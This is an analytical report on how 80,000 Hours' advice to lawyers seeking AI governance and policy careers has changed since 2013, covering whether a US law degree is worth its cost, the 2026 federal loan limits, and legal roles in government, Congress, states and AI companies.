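# 80,000 Hours' advice on legal careers in AI governance and policy

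## 80,000 Hours and how its view of legal careers has changed

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Its name is a rough count of the hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). According to its archive page, *All our research*, it has studied the question since 2011. It offers a career guide, a podcast, a job board, articles on global problems and free one-on-one advice. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out where their time and money help others most.

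80,000 Hours now works mainly on AI. In 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI here means an AI system that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. 80,000 Hours reasoned that the risks are large, that few people work on reducing them, and that most of the very best careers for doing good are therefore in this area. Its advice on AI covers two broad fields. One is technical safety research, which is about how to build AI systems that behave as their makers intend. The other is AI governance and policy, which covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that constrain how people build and use AI. Most lawyers who move into AI work join this second field.

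80,000 Hours has no article on AI law as a career. In August 2026, its archive had 15 items tagged "Law" and 99 tagged "AI policy". A listing from early 2026 had the same 15 law items but only 81 on AI policy. Of the ten law items listed in 2025, seven were podcast episodes. Only two of those episodes were about AI, one on a Californian AI bill and one on OpenAI's nonprofit status. The other five covered prisons, crime prevention, neurotechnology and India's response to COVID-19. A lawyer who wants advice on AI mostly has to piece it together from pages written for a wider audience.

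### How 80,000 Hours makes and rates its advice

80,000 Hours gives much of its advice in career reviews, articles that each cover one career path and usually include pros, cons, facts about who suits it, and a rating. Two of the ratings, "Recommended" and "Sometimes recommended", matter for lawyers. *AI policy in the US government* (2026) rates work on AI inside the US government "Recommended", meaning that the career may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have a social impact. "Sometimes recommended" depends more on the individual. *AI safety advocacy* (2026) gives advocacy this rating, with a note that limits the endorsement to people whose fit is especially good. US law school has the same rating, on the condition that the student has a clear plan for using the degree on an important problem. Neither rating comes with a number, so a reader can't tell how far apart the two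 are.

Both ratings depend on personal fit, which is how well a person is likely to do in a given job, compared with others who might do it. The advice also relies on the idea of career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that let someone do more good later. *The US AI policy landscape*, an 80,000 Hours guide from November 2025, gives four questions for judging how much career capital a job would provide: whom you will meet, what you will learn, which skills you will develop, and how strong a credential the job is. Nearly all of this advice treats a law degree as career capital, which may help someone do more good in a later job.

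The advice is based mostly on conversations. For its 2019 article on US AI policy, 80,000 Hours spoke to three senior US government officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers, several outside advisers to government, and some AI researchers and foundation staff. That is a respectable list for a career guide, but these people had made it into government or close to it, and those who tried and failed would probably tell a different story. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that it had not been able to vet officials' stories about the good they had done in office.

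80,000 Hours' *Should you go to law school in the US* draws on public sources and the experiences of people who had recently attended or considered law school. 80,000 Hours asked readers to treat it as "best guesses" and not as an empirical study. The newer reviews carry a label for the depth of research, which is "medium-depth" for US government work and "in-depth" for policy research and for advocacy. These labels describe how much effort went into the research, but the reviews still rely on staff judgement.

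80,000 Hours' funding is a further reason for some caution. In an August 2024 footnote, it named Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, as its biggest funder. The footnote was attached to a link to Open Philanthropy's post about the kinds of people it would like to see in AI governance. The grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also appears among the top organisations in 80,000 Hours' 2026 review, *AI policy and strategy research*, with the note "disclaimer: our main funder". 80,000 Hours therefore discloses the conflict of interest, but the review gives no criterion for listing an organisation beyond the staff's view that its research is especially likely to help.

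### From a lawyer's salary to a government post, 2013 to 2022

The earliest advice to lawyers was about donating money rather than AI. In June 2013 William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote *Which field of law should you go into?*, a guest post for the website of Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center. It addressed students choosing between an "ethical" job, such as public defence, and better-paid corporate law. MacAskill argued that a student could often do more good by taking the corporate job and donating a large part of the salary, a strategy known as earning to give.

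MacAskill gave two reasons. The first was that a person makes a difference only by doing what would not have happened anyway. Competition for public-interest jobs is fierce, so the runner-up would probably do the work nearly as well. But the runner-up for a corporate job would be unlikely to give much away, since the average American household donates less than 5% of its income. The second was that charities differ enormously in what they achieve per dollar. Training and providing a guide dog costs about $40,000, he wrote, while curing one person of blinding trachoma costs less than $25. A donor can send money to the best charity and switch when a better one turns up, while an employee can work on only one cause at a time.

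MacAskill's first argument depends on how much worse the runner-up for a public defender's job would be, but he offered no evidence on this. Both of his arguments also apply to any well-paid job, so they favor corporate law only as long as no other job pays better for the same effort. 80,000 Hours itself took up the idea in a career review of UK commercial law as a way to earn to give.

By 2019, 80,000 Hours was advising lawyers to work in government. *Working in US AI policy* (2019) came out of the interviews with officials and staffers. The version now online was revised in July 2023, but the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, preserves the original summary. In that summary, 80,000 Hours told thoughtful Americans that AI policy might be one of their highest-impact options, particularly if they had attended or could get into "a top grad school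 in law, policy, international relations or machine learning". The original list of graduate programmes was more selective. For law, it included a JD (Juris Doctor, the US professional law degree, normally three years after a bachelor's) from Yale or Harvard, or possibly from another of the top six schools.

The 2023 revision left the sentence about law schools unchanged but softened much of the text around it. "Room for hundreds of people" became "potentially room", and the best US posts, previously described as closed to foreigners, were now called much harder for them to get.

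80,000 Hours' argument for a law degree rested mostly on its value in reaching senior government posts, and very little on the legal knowledge it provides. It reasoned that elected officials are generalists who rely on specialists both to set their priorities and to carry them out. To give a sense of scale, it divided the federal discretionary budget by the number of officials at each level and arrived at $425 million a year for each political appointee. It called this a very rough heuristic and closer to an upper bound. The text gives the budget as $1.2 trillion, but the results fit a figure of about $1.7 trillion. In the revised text, 80,000 Hours also guessed that an average reader who took a federal job in Washington had a better than 6% chance of reaching the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials, and it treated attending a top law or policy school as a factor in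 those odds.

A more general career review followed, which appeared on the forum in November 2021 as *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. It rated the path "Recommended" but had less advice for lawyers. Its sample jobs were at places such as the White House science office, the National Security Council, the defence research agencies and Chinese think tanks. Aspiring researchers had to be able to get into a top-ten graduate school "in a relevant area", but the review didn't name a field. It recommended the path mainly because so few people were working in the area. Perhaps 20 to 50 people did full-time technical safety research, but only a handful worked on AI strategy and policy with a long-term perspective.

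In September 2022, 80,000 Hours published a review of law school, adapted from a separate guide, apparently *Law school why and when part 1*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the US. AI is one of several applications in the review, along with animal welfare, biosecurity and the ownership of resources in outer space. The reason for considering law school is again to work in government. 80,000 Hours regarded policy work as one of the most promising careers and the US federal government as unusually powerful, and it noted that senior posts there often go to people with formal credentials.

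The 2022 review differs from MacAskill's 2013 advice on donating. 80,000 Hours wrote that the highest-paid legal jobs are selective, demanding and uncertain, and that an applicant good enough for a top law school who also has above-average quantitative skills could probably go into finance or consulting without three years of study and tuition. Some of the difference comes from the audience. MacAskill wrote for people already in law school, who had spent some of the time and money, while the review is for people deciding whether to go. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours strongly encouraged practising lawyers who already donate to continue, but it also warned that student loans may push graduates into corporate jobs that are unlikely to be among their best options, even counting what they could give away. That warning applies to MacAskill's readers too, so 80,000 Hours' view did change, and this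 is the clearest change for lawyers in the whole sequence. It still recommends earning to give more generally, and in April 2026 its site menu listed the strategy among its top career paths.

### Governance moves into first place, 2023 and 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, 80,000 Hours rewrote and renamed its general review. The condensed version, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, begins with the surge of interest in regulating AI after ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which might open the way for policies to reduce catastrophic risks. The organisation acknowledged that a lot of uncertainty remained about which strategies were best. In its 2023 revision of the US article, it counted shared norms, best practice and private contracts as AI policy, alongside formal rules. Lawyers can help with several of these, but the definition doesn't make AI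 policy a specifically legal field.

In August 2024, AI governance and policy swapped places with technical safety research to become the top career path on 80,000 Hours' list. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives nine reasons for the change, including a sharp rise in the number of governance jobs and governments that seemed readier to act than a few years before. The field was also still less developed than technical research, and policy posts inside the leading AI companies had turned out to matter for how the technology progresses.

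Other reasons concern the need for governance work. Companies had begun to push back against rules meant to reduce risk, so sensible proposals might need more advocates. Governance also matters for dangers that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers intended, such as catastrophic misuse, stable totalitarianism and the possible suffering of digital minds. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that such dangers make up most of the bad outcomes. Fiercer competition might require strategic decisions that allow more time for safety work. A technical breakthrough would protect people only if developers applied it consistently, which probably requires rules.

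The last two reasons were that experts had grown excited about technical governance, which is policy work that needs technical knowledge of AI, and that many people with strong technical records were choosing governance over research.

Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The one about applying a breakthrough consistently seems the most durable, since it doesn't depend on the job market or on who holds office. The movement of technical talent is weaker evidence. It shows what well-informed peers believed, but each able person who joins also makes the next a little less necessary. The claim about governments has a mixed record. One of the four examples of recent action was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. States have done more. According to a later account by 80,000 Hours, California and New York have both passed laws on the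 most advanced AI models, while the White House issued an order in December 2025 aimed at weakening state rules.

None of the nine reasons mentions legal skill. Law comes up in the update through "clarifying liability law", one of six policy approaches then under debate, and through an interview about California's AI bill SB 1047 with Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The update ranked a field that lawyers might join more highly, but the advice on whether to study law did not change.

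### Less time and narrower reviews, 2025 and 2026

The guide of November 2025 covers where to work in US AI policy, from the White House to state legislatures, and adds a new concern about time. Much of its advice depends on policy windows, short periods when a previously blocked change becomes possible, and on AI timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI systems with transformative abilities will arrive. For readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours suggested shorter or part-time master's degrees over "lengthy JDs or PhDs". According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Benjamin Todd, another co-founder, argued on the podcast in May 2026 that people should weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage.

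In 2026, 80,000 Hours published narrower reviews of particular kinds of policy work, which vary in how much they mention law. For US government work, it listed law degrees as useful qualifications, along with policy master's degrees and PhDs, and said that senior roles often require or strongly prefer such degrees. For research, it gave administrative law as an example of useful expertise and listed the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that does legal research on AI and advises governments, among its top organisations. *Technical governance* is for people with quantitative training. For advocacy, 80,000 Hours named politics, government, public relations, communications and journalism as good backgrounds, but not law.

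Despite appearances, the 2026 page on government is consistent with the guide published a few months earlier, because the two address different questions. A law degree can be valuable to someone who has one and still be a poor use of the next three years for someone who doesn't. 80,000 Hours treats PhDs the same way. It called them generally not worth the time for a policy career in a footnote to the 2025 guide, yet included them on the 2026 list. Its advice on law degrees has therefore shifted in emphasis since 2022. 80,000 Hours still believes that a law degree creates opportunities in government, but it has become less sure that a student starting now will be able to take them in time.

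### Old pages beside new ones

The history is hard to follow on the website because 80,000 Hours handles its old pages in different ways. It rewrote its general review of AI policy careers in place, so the 2021, 2023 and 2024 texts are versions of the same page, now titled "AI governance and policy". In April 2026 the site menu still listed that page first among AI careers, although the last update in the archive dates from August 2024. In June 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board page for LawAI still linked to the review under its old title, "Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation".

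The 2019 article on US policy is also still online. A banner at the top sends readers to the November 2025 guide for the latest analysis, and the guide links to the old article as further reading.

The law school review has no such banner, though it is the page prospective law students are most likely to find. It has been edited since 2022, because it links to the August 2024 podcast episode with Calvin, but it still describes Ron Klain as White House chief of staff, a job he left in February 2023. Its comparison of law school with shorter master's degrees predates the 2025 guide, and it doesn't mention that the time a JD takes may now matter more.

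## Whether a law degree is worth getting

80,000 Hours makes its fullest argument for getting a JD in the 2022 law school review. It gives three reasons: the degree is a valuable credential for senior government jobs, law students learn how courts and agencies can block a policy, and some valuable jobs require a JD. Law school may therefore be worth the cost for someone with a clear plan.

The evidence on the value of a law degree is mostly examples of lawyers who succeeded. When 80,000 Hours wrote the review, people with law degrees made up a majority of US senators, more than a third of representatives and 16 of the 50 state governors. These figures don't show that a law degree helps people win office. Many students choose law school because they already want a political career, and the figures leave out lawyers who tried and failed.

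In a 2017 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, about 16% of congressional staffers in Washington had a JD and about 30% had a master's degree in some field, so more than half had neither. The survey figures aren't broken down by seniority, so lawyers could still be concentrated in the most influential jobs. Credentials seem to matter more in the White House, though how much depends on the president. According to 80,000 Hours' 2025 guide, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staffers under President Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term. Those figures cover degrees of every kind, so they are better evidence about elite universities than about law degrees.

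The argument that a law degree provides useful knowledge is easier to defend. Law students learn to ask whether an agency has the authority to do what it proposes, whether a judge might read a rule differently from its drafters, and when a court might step in. A course in administrative law, for example, covers how far a federal agency can regulate in a new area, which is clearly relevant to AI. In its 2026 review of government work, 80,000 Hours wrote that implementation, including "drafting language that holds up", is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people can learn enough law to do research without a JD. It treats the general skills that law school builds, such as writing and analysis, as "fringe benefits" that most people could get more cheaply elsewhere.

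The strongest argument for a law degree is that some jobs require one. With rare exceptions, nobody can be a litigator, a general counsel or an attorney-adviser in a federal agency without it. This is decisive for people who want to practise law, but it gives someone who wants a policy role little reason to get the degree.

### Why the rating is only "sometimes recommended"

A JD takes three years and is expensive and demanding. In 2021, many highly ranked private schools charged nearly $70,000 a year in tuition and fees, before rent and food, although some state universities charged state residents less than $20,000. Many first-year students report spending 50 to 60 hours a week on coursework. This often drops to 30 or 40 hours after the first year, but 80,000 Hours warns that severe burnout is relatively common during or after the degree.

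Law school also pulls people towards corporate firms. Students spend three years among classmates who mostly want those jobs, and many graduate with large loans to repay. Ten months after graduation, 76% of the class of 2021 had jobs that required passing a bar exam. The share was 87% at Harvard and 96% at Columbia. 80,000 Hours also says, based on anecdotal evidence, that many people who enter law school planning to work in policy end up practising law instead.

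That is why the rating depends on having a clear plan. 80,000 Hours thinks that many people go to law school partly to put off deciding what to do, and that the degree won't make the decision for them. The advice seems right, but a plan may protect students less than 80,000 Hours suggests, since the people who meant to work in policy and ended up practising law also had one.

A student can reduce some of these costs. Several top schools outside Harvard, Yale and Stanford offer large merit scholarships, and the University of Chicago uses full- and half-tuition awards to attract students who would otherwise go to those three. Most top schools also help graduates in lower-paid public-interest jobs repay their loans. At the more generous schools, this can leave a graduate with around $40,000 a year after tax and loan payments, and the school often forgives any remaining debt after ten years.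 The terms vary widely, so applicants need to read them carefully.

Lawyers who commented on the original forum guide were divided. The most critical was a Canadian government lawyer who had enjoyed law school but, looking back, would not have gone. The lawyer thought that nothing about being a lawyer uniquely equips a person to improve the world, and that most people motivated by effective altruism should probably avoid the profession. The lawyer also said that legal training has few natural points at which to change direction, and that the decade after applying had felt "very automatic". The guide's contributors replied that this matched much of what they had heard from other lawyers. The account describes how someone can drift through a legal career without making a bad decision, though it is one person's experience in a different country.

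The same commenter advised people to try other work first. 80,000 Hours similarly suggests options such as working in a congressional office or think tank for two or three years, or as a paralegal for a year or two for those who expect to practise law. Quicker tests include sitting in on a law class, reading an edited court opinion and taking a practice admissions exam.

### How much the choice of school matters

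Several contributors to the review warned readers to think carefully before accepting a place at a law school outside the top 14 in the *US News and World Report* rankings. Tuition at lower-ranked schools is often similar, but career outcomes can be very different. Far more people want the best legal jobs in government, litigation and advocacy than can get them, so employers often filter applicants by where they studied.

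80,000 Hours thinks a law school's rank matters less for jobs where the hiring manager isn't a lawyer, as in some congressional offices and think tanks. Grades also matter less for policy roles that don't involve practising law, especially for students at well-known schools. A student with a firm policy plan could aim only to pass, and spend the time saved on internships or research. But they would lose access to the most selective government legal offices, which usually want high grades.

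A graduate of New York University's law school commented on the guide that most of their professional contacts were not lawyers and were less likely to recognise NYU's name than Columbia's, although the two schools were tied in the rankings at the time. Non-lawyers may care less about a school's legal ranking but still be impressed by a famous university, so for policy work the university's name could matter more than the law school's exact place in the top 14.

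### The 2025 advice on shorter degrees

In November 2025, 80,000 Hours advised choosing a short master's over a JD, but only for readers who expect the key decisions within three to five years. It also suggested that these readers consider fellowships that place people in government quickly, or jobs in Congress, which often require only a bachelor's degree.

The footnote to this advice is only about PhDs, which 80,000 Hours argues can take six years or more and usually have limited value outside academia and certain technical niches. Neither reason applies well to a JD, which takes half as long and has obvious uses in government. The only remaining objection is that three years may be too long, but that is just one year more than a typical master's.

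This advice mostly fits with the 2026 review of government work, where 80,000 Hours still calls law degrees useful, since a degree can be worth having but not worth starting now. Some tension remains, depending on the part of government. 80,000 Hours also says there that these degrees can let people enter the bureaucracy at a higher level, and it generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion takes so long. For someone set on a federal agency, three years of law school might be no slower than working up from the bottom. Strong congressional staffers can rise quickly without a graduate degree, so law school would almost certainly be the slower route in Congress.

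### A worked comparison

Someone with a bachelor's degree could start a course in autumn 2027. Three to five years from the guide's publication is roughly late 2028 to late 2030.

| Option | Finishes | Between late 2028 and late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time JD | Spring 2030 | One summer internship, then about six months of full-time work |
| Two-year master's | Spring 2029 | About 18 months of full-time work |
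| Job in Congress from early 2027 | No degree | At work throughout |
| Part-time JD in Washington | Spring 2031 | At work throughout, with evening or weekend classes |

A JD looks like a poor choice on this timetable. A graduate who wanted to practise would also spend part of those six months on the bar exam. Another problem is that the student would be halfway through the second year when a new presidential term begins in January 2029. 80,000 Hours notes that new administrations often recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and that junior researchers sometimes follow a senior colleague into government.

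The master's degree doesn't look very good either. 80,000 Hours estimates that a strong congressional staffer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years. Someone who started in early 2027 could get there between early 2029 and early 2030. A master's graduate who started at the same level in mid-2029 would get there in mid-2031 at the earliest. The degree might allow a more senior start, but on these estimates, taking a job now looks better than either degree for a reader who expects the key decisions by 2030.

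A part-time JD is a reasonable compromise for some people. These programmes typically take four years, and 80,000 Hours describes those at Georgetown and George Washington University as well regarded. Students can gain policy experience during the years that matter and still earn the degree. But a part-time JD would be hard to combine with a job in Congress, where staffers often work more than 60 hours a week during sessions. A think tank job with regular hours would fit better.

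People with a law degree from another country have a faster option, the LLM, a master's in law that typically takes one year at a US school. A lawyer who started one in autumn 2027 would finish before the window opened.

All of this depends on the dates. If the window opened and closed a year later, the JD graduate would have about 18 months in it instead of six. If the most important decisions came in the mid-2030s, the extra year of study would hardly matter, but the stronger credential might. 80,000 Hours offers the three-to-five-year window as something a reader may believe, not as its own forecast. It adds that building some career capital is often still worthwhile, except for people highly confident that AGI will arrive very soon, for example by 2027. A student already in the second year of a JD will graduate in 2028, before the window opens.

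### Federal loan limits since July 2026

Paying for a JD has become harder since 80,000 Hours wrote its review. Until recently, graduate students could borrow up to the full cost of their course, including living expenses, through a federal programme called Grad PLUS. Congress ended it for new borrowers from July 1, 2026. JD students can now borrow up to $50,000 a year from the federal government and $200,000 in total, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Student Loan Provisions* (2026). Students on most other graduate courses can borrow up to $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total.

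The federal loan limit for a JD is well below the price of a top school. Georgetown Law's *Tuition & Cost of Attendance* puts the cost of a full-time JD at $124,600 for 2026–27, including $87,588 in tuition. A student who borrowed the federal maximum would need another $74,600 a year, or $223,800 over three years at constant prices, from scholarships, savings, family or private lenders. Harvard Law School's *Cost of Attendance* lists similar tuition of $84,400. Both tuition figures are at least a fifth higher than the $70,000 in 80,000 Hours' review. Stephen Brown, an assistant dean at Fordham University's law school, told the ABA Journal that only 13 law schools cost less than $50,000 a year in total.

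Many students are turning to private lenders. Blake (2026) reported in *Trump admin's student loan limits push borrowers to private lenders* that graduate lending by Sallie Mae, a large private lender, rose 119% in a year to about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers all graduate students, not just law students. The ABA Journal's *Finalized student loan limits will impact law students, law schools* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, which found that nearly 40% of students whose borrowing exceeds the new limits might not get a private loan without a co-signer.

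The type of loan matters as well as the amount for anyone planning a career in government, because private loans often don't qualify for the federal scheme that forgives the debts of people in public service. Nancy Conneely of the AccessLex Institute, a nonprofit that works on legal education, told the ABA Journal that fewer graduates might therefore take lower-paid public jobs. This makes 80,000 Hours' warning about debt and corporate law more serious than it was in 2022. Some schools have responded with their own help. Washington University in St. Louis, for example, lends new JD students up to $25,000 a year at 7.5%, which helps but is well short of the gap at a school as expensive as Georgetown.

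The new limits affect master's students too, and a master's in public policy doesn't qualify for the higher limit that applies to "professional" degrees such as law. A court case has temporarily changed the list of professional degrees, but NASFAA's *Temporary Changes to Professional Student Loan Limits* (2026) shows law on both the original and the temporary list, and public policy on neither. In Blake's example, a graduate course costing $45,000 a year would leave a student $24,500 short. Even so, a master's would have to cost more than $95,000 a year to leave as large an annual gap as Georgetown's JD, and the student would usually have to cover that gap for two years instead of three. On balance, the changes strengthen the case for the shorter degree.

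A student could also take a master's now and a JD later. According to AccessLex's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act FAQs* (2025), borrowing for a master's counts towards the $200,000 limit for a JD. Two years at the master's maximum would use $41,000 and leave $159,000, enough for three years of law school at $50,000 a year.

Part-time students can borrow less each year, in proportion to their course load. Someone taking three-quarters of a full load could borrow $37,500. George Washington University Law School's *Cost of Attendance* lists tuition at $2,740 per credit for 2026–27, so 20 credits in a year would cost $54,800. A part-time student has a salary to help with this, but junior policy salaries are often low, so part-time study works best for people with savings or an employer who will contribute.

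### AI and the value of legal training

AI could also reduce the value of legal training, a risk that 80,000 Hours does not discuss in its law school review. Junior lawyers spend much of their time finding relevant cases, reviewing documents and writing first drafts, all of which language models can increasingly do. If employers hire fewer juniors as a result, a student who starts in 2027 could graduate in 2030 with more private debt and fewer ways to repay it. The corporate job that many law students treat as a fallback would then be less reliable.

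People often argue that professional rules and courts will slow the automation of legal work. In general, only members of the bar can give clients legal advice or represent them in court, and the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, even if another person or an AI model drafted it. Those rules are unlikely to change as fast as the models do. But they don't guarantee anyone a job, since one experienced lawyer with good software may be able to supervise work that used to need several juniors.

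The reply is also much weaker for policy work, because nobody needs a licence to write a memo on what an agency may regulate. A congressional staffer without a JD can already ask a model for a first answer to that question. Legal training would still help the staffer notice when the answer is wrong, which may matter a lot when a bill depends on it. But if AI makes basic legal knowledge easy to get, the case for a JD will rest more on the licence and the credential, and people who don't plan to practise will get only the credential.

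## Legal jobs in government, AI companies and research organisations

Most of the employers that 80,000 Hours recommends for AI work offer both policy jobs, where a JD helps, and jobs practising law, which require one.

| Employer | Practising law | Policy role |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Advising officials on what export-control law allows | Deciding which chips to control |
| State government | Enforcing the law in an attorney general's office | Working on bills for a legislator |
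| AI company | In-house counsel | Policy team |
| Nonprofit | General counsel or litigator | Researcher or advocate |

80,000 Hours is more confident about the policy roles. It says policymaking in the executive branch may be among the best options for law graduates, but that it hasn't researched litigation or contract design much. Its examples of successful law graduates, who include former Goldman Sachs head Lloyd Blankfein and financial columnist Matt Levine, show that a law degree leaves many careers open, but they don't help much with choosing one in AI.

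The November 2025 guide is more useful here and covers five kinds of institution: the White House, federal departments and agencies, Congress, state governments, and think tanks and advocacy groups. 80,000 Hours doesn't rank all five, but it thinks federal policy usually has greater potential impact than state policy. It suggests asking whether an office controls money or rules directly, or can reliably influence the people who do.

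### The White House and federal agencies

About 2,000 White House staff help the president direct an executive branch of roughly three million people. For AI, 80,000 Hours highlights the White House Office, the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the vice president's office, and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and regulations. A lawyer in one of these offices might work out whether existing law lets the president do what a draft order says. This question comes up often because recent presidents have relied on new readings of old laws, and the courts haven't always agreed with them.

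Few people start their careers there, and most staff arrive with years of experience. Getting a security clearance can take more than a year. Political appointees usually leave by the end of the administration. All staff have to advance the president's policies, even ones they disagree with.

The Commerce Department may offer a lawyer more direct work on AI. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips American companies can sell abroad, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for national security risks. Export controls depend heavily on exact definitions. After the US restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia designed new chips that fell just below the limits, so the department tightened the rule a year later.

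Agencies also employ attorney-advisers, lawyers who interpret the agency's rules and help apply them. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of an office that develops medical defences against biological threats and the Treasury office that runs sanctions. Neither works mainly on AI, so the lawyers who advise Commerce on export controls would be a better example. 80,000 Hours also mentions State Department lawyers who negotiate arms control agreements and check that countries comply. An AI treaty would need similar skills, but these examples involve existing weapons. The department has reorganised its arms control bureau since the review came out, so applicants won't find it under the old name.

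In 2022, 80,000 Hours said that practising law could be an especially valuable way into the federal government. In 2026, it generally advised against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step towards AI policy, because promotion is slow. Civil servants keep their jobs when the president changes, but they mostly carry out existing policy. Political appointees have more say over strategy, though they almost always need ties to the president's party.

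These two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. New law graduates usually start as government lawyers at around grade 11 of a 15-grade pay scale, while people with only a bachelor's degree often start at grade 5 or 7. The 2026 advice also makes an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant career capital from outside government. But a higher grade doesn't guarantee influence over AI policy. A lawyer in the sanctions office could spend years on work unrelated to AI and then have to start again in a policy role. A government legal job makes most sense in an office that already deals with AI, or for someone who would be happy practising government law anyway.

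The Presidential Management Fellowship was one of the quicker routes into government. It placed people with advanced degrees, including new lawyers, in federal agencies for two years. The programme has closed, after President Trump ordered an end to it in February 2025, but 80,000 Hours still recommends it in its 2026 review of policy research.

80,000 Hours thinks government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance jobs. Officials might tie AI safety to one political camp, reassure the public about risks that nobody has dealt with, or block a technology that would have done a lot of good. A bad policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. 80,000 Hours recommends ruling out actions that could do a lot of harm, learning from experienced people, and avoiding projects beyond one's abilities.

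80,000 Hours' advice on the Defense Department is inconsistent. In its 2025 guide, it named the department as an especially promising place to work. In its 2026 review of government work, it warned of significant potential for harm there and said it hadn't recommended many of the department's jobs. A lawyer there could do important work helping decide whether an autonomous weapon complies with the laws of war, but the job would suit few people who object to the weapon itself.

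### Congress

80,000 Hours says that in Congress, as a rule of thumb, Senate offices matter more than House offices, committees more than members' personal offices, and the majority party more than the minority. It notes that an influential member can still matter more than a whole committee.

The difference between committees and personal offices matters most for someone who wants to write laws. Personal staff work for one member and handle many subjects and constituents' requests. Committee staff specialise and are more involved in drafting and amending bills. Committee jobs are harder to get, so people often start in the office of a member who is active on AI and move to a committee later. Committees also hire lawyers as counsel.

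Nonpartisan lawyers in the Offices of the Legislative Counsel write much of the exact wording of bills, turning the ideas of members of Congress and their staff into legal text. The 2026 review doesn't mention these offices. They would suit a lawyer who is good at drafting and doesn't want to join a party, though their lawyers don't choose which policies to write up.

80,000 Hours lists the committees most likely to handle AI. The Senate Commerce Committee has been particularly active, and the Senate Judiciary Committee deals with harms such as deepfakes and algorithmic bias. The House Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its name, but it works mostly on copyright and patents, so a lawyer worried about catastrophic risks should probably look elsewhere. The Armed Services Committees may be a better choice than they first appear, because bills rarely pass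 on their own and the annual defence bill, one of the few that Congress reliably passes, often includes other policies.

Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, and switching parties later is rare. Starting pay is low, and staffers can lose their jobs if the member they work for loses an election.

### State governments

For jobs in state government, 80,000 Hours recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. It thinks the best jobs are usually in the legislature, the governor's office, or an agency that carries out AI rules. States often act much faster than Congress, partly because many have legislatures controlled by a single party. Their staffs are smaller and have less technical expertise, so one good hire can make a big difference. The workload is uneven, though. Texas does most of its lawmaking in five months every two years, and some jobs last only for the legislative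 session.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, shows what the legal work involves. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Such a law has to define which developers count as large and what counts as an incident, and according to 80,000 Hours, major developers argued over definitions and scope until the final hours. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, dropped a requirement for outside audits and limited the bill to the biggest companies to keep it moving. A lawyer on either side would have needed to know how much each change weakened the law.

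The main drawback is preemption, meaning that federal law can override state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws. Senators tried a narrower version that made about $500 million in broadband funding conditional on states agreeing not to pass new AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump's December 2025 order instead uses lawsuits and conditions on federal funding, and calls for a federal framework that would override state laws. Overriding a state law requires action by Congress, or by an agency using power Congress has given it, so an executive order can't do it alone. The threat of preemption also creates legal work, because states need lawyers to defend their laws in the meantime.

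State attorneys general deserve more attention than they get in this advice. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated and required several safeguards. Delaware isn't on 80,000 Hours' list of five states, but many large American companies incorporate there, which gives its officials unusual power over how those companies govern themselves.

### AI companies

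In-house lawyers at companies such as Google DeepMind advise on compliance. 80,000 Hours says senior ones often also take part in strategic decisions, and may represent the policy or governance teams in meetings of top executives. This could matter a lot when a company decides whether to release a model. Executives who aren't persuaded by arguments about catastrophe may still listen to a lawyer who tells them they could be sued.

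The case against these jobs is that they may help a company build dangerous AI sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), last substantially updated in August 2024, rates the path "it's complicated". It favours jobs in safety research, information security, some governance work, and the design of company policies for releasing models safely. It advises most people to avoid jobs in areas like sales, fundraising, product and operations, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to feel very good about helping it succeed.

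Legal jobs appear on neither list, so a lawyer has to look at what each job involves. Writing a company's safety commitments, or making sure it complies with SB 53, is close to the governance work that 80,000 Hours favours. Negotiating a data centre contract or a funding round mainly helps the company grow. Many in-house jobs probably involve some of both, and a company can change what a lawyer works on after hiring them.

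80,000 Hours isn't convinced by the argument that taking a harmful job makes little difference because someone else would do it anyway. The person a company hires is probably better than the next candidate, and the effect of replacing someone is usually too hard to work out. This is quite a change from MacAskill's 2013 advice to law students, which relied on comparing them with the next candidate.

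Governance staff also have a conflict of interest when they help shape rules for their own employer and its competitors. Owning shares in the company can make it harder to leave, and a government might hesitate to hire someone who still holds them. The review doesn't discuss lawyers' duty to keep a client's secrets, which continues after they leave and has only narrow exceptions that vary by state. 80,000 Hours suggests that employees who see something really harmful consider complaining internally, resigning or whistleblowing. An in-house lawyer can still complain internally or resign, but going public is much riskier for a lawyer than for an engineer.

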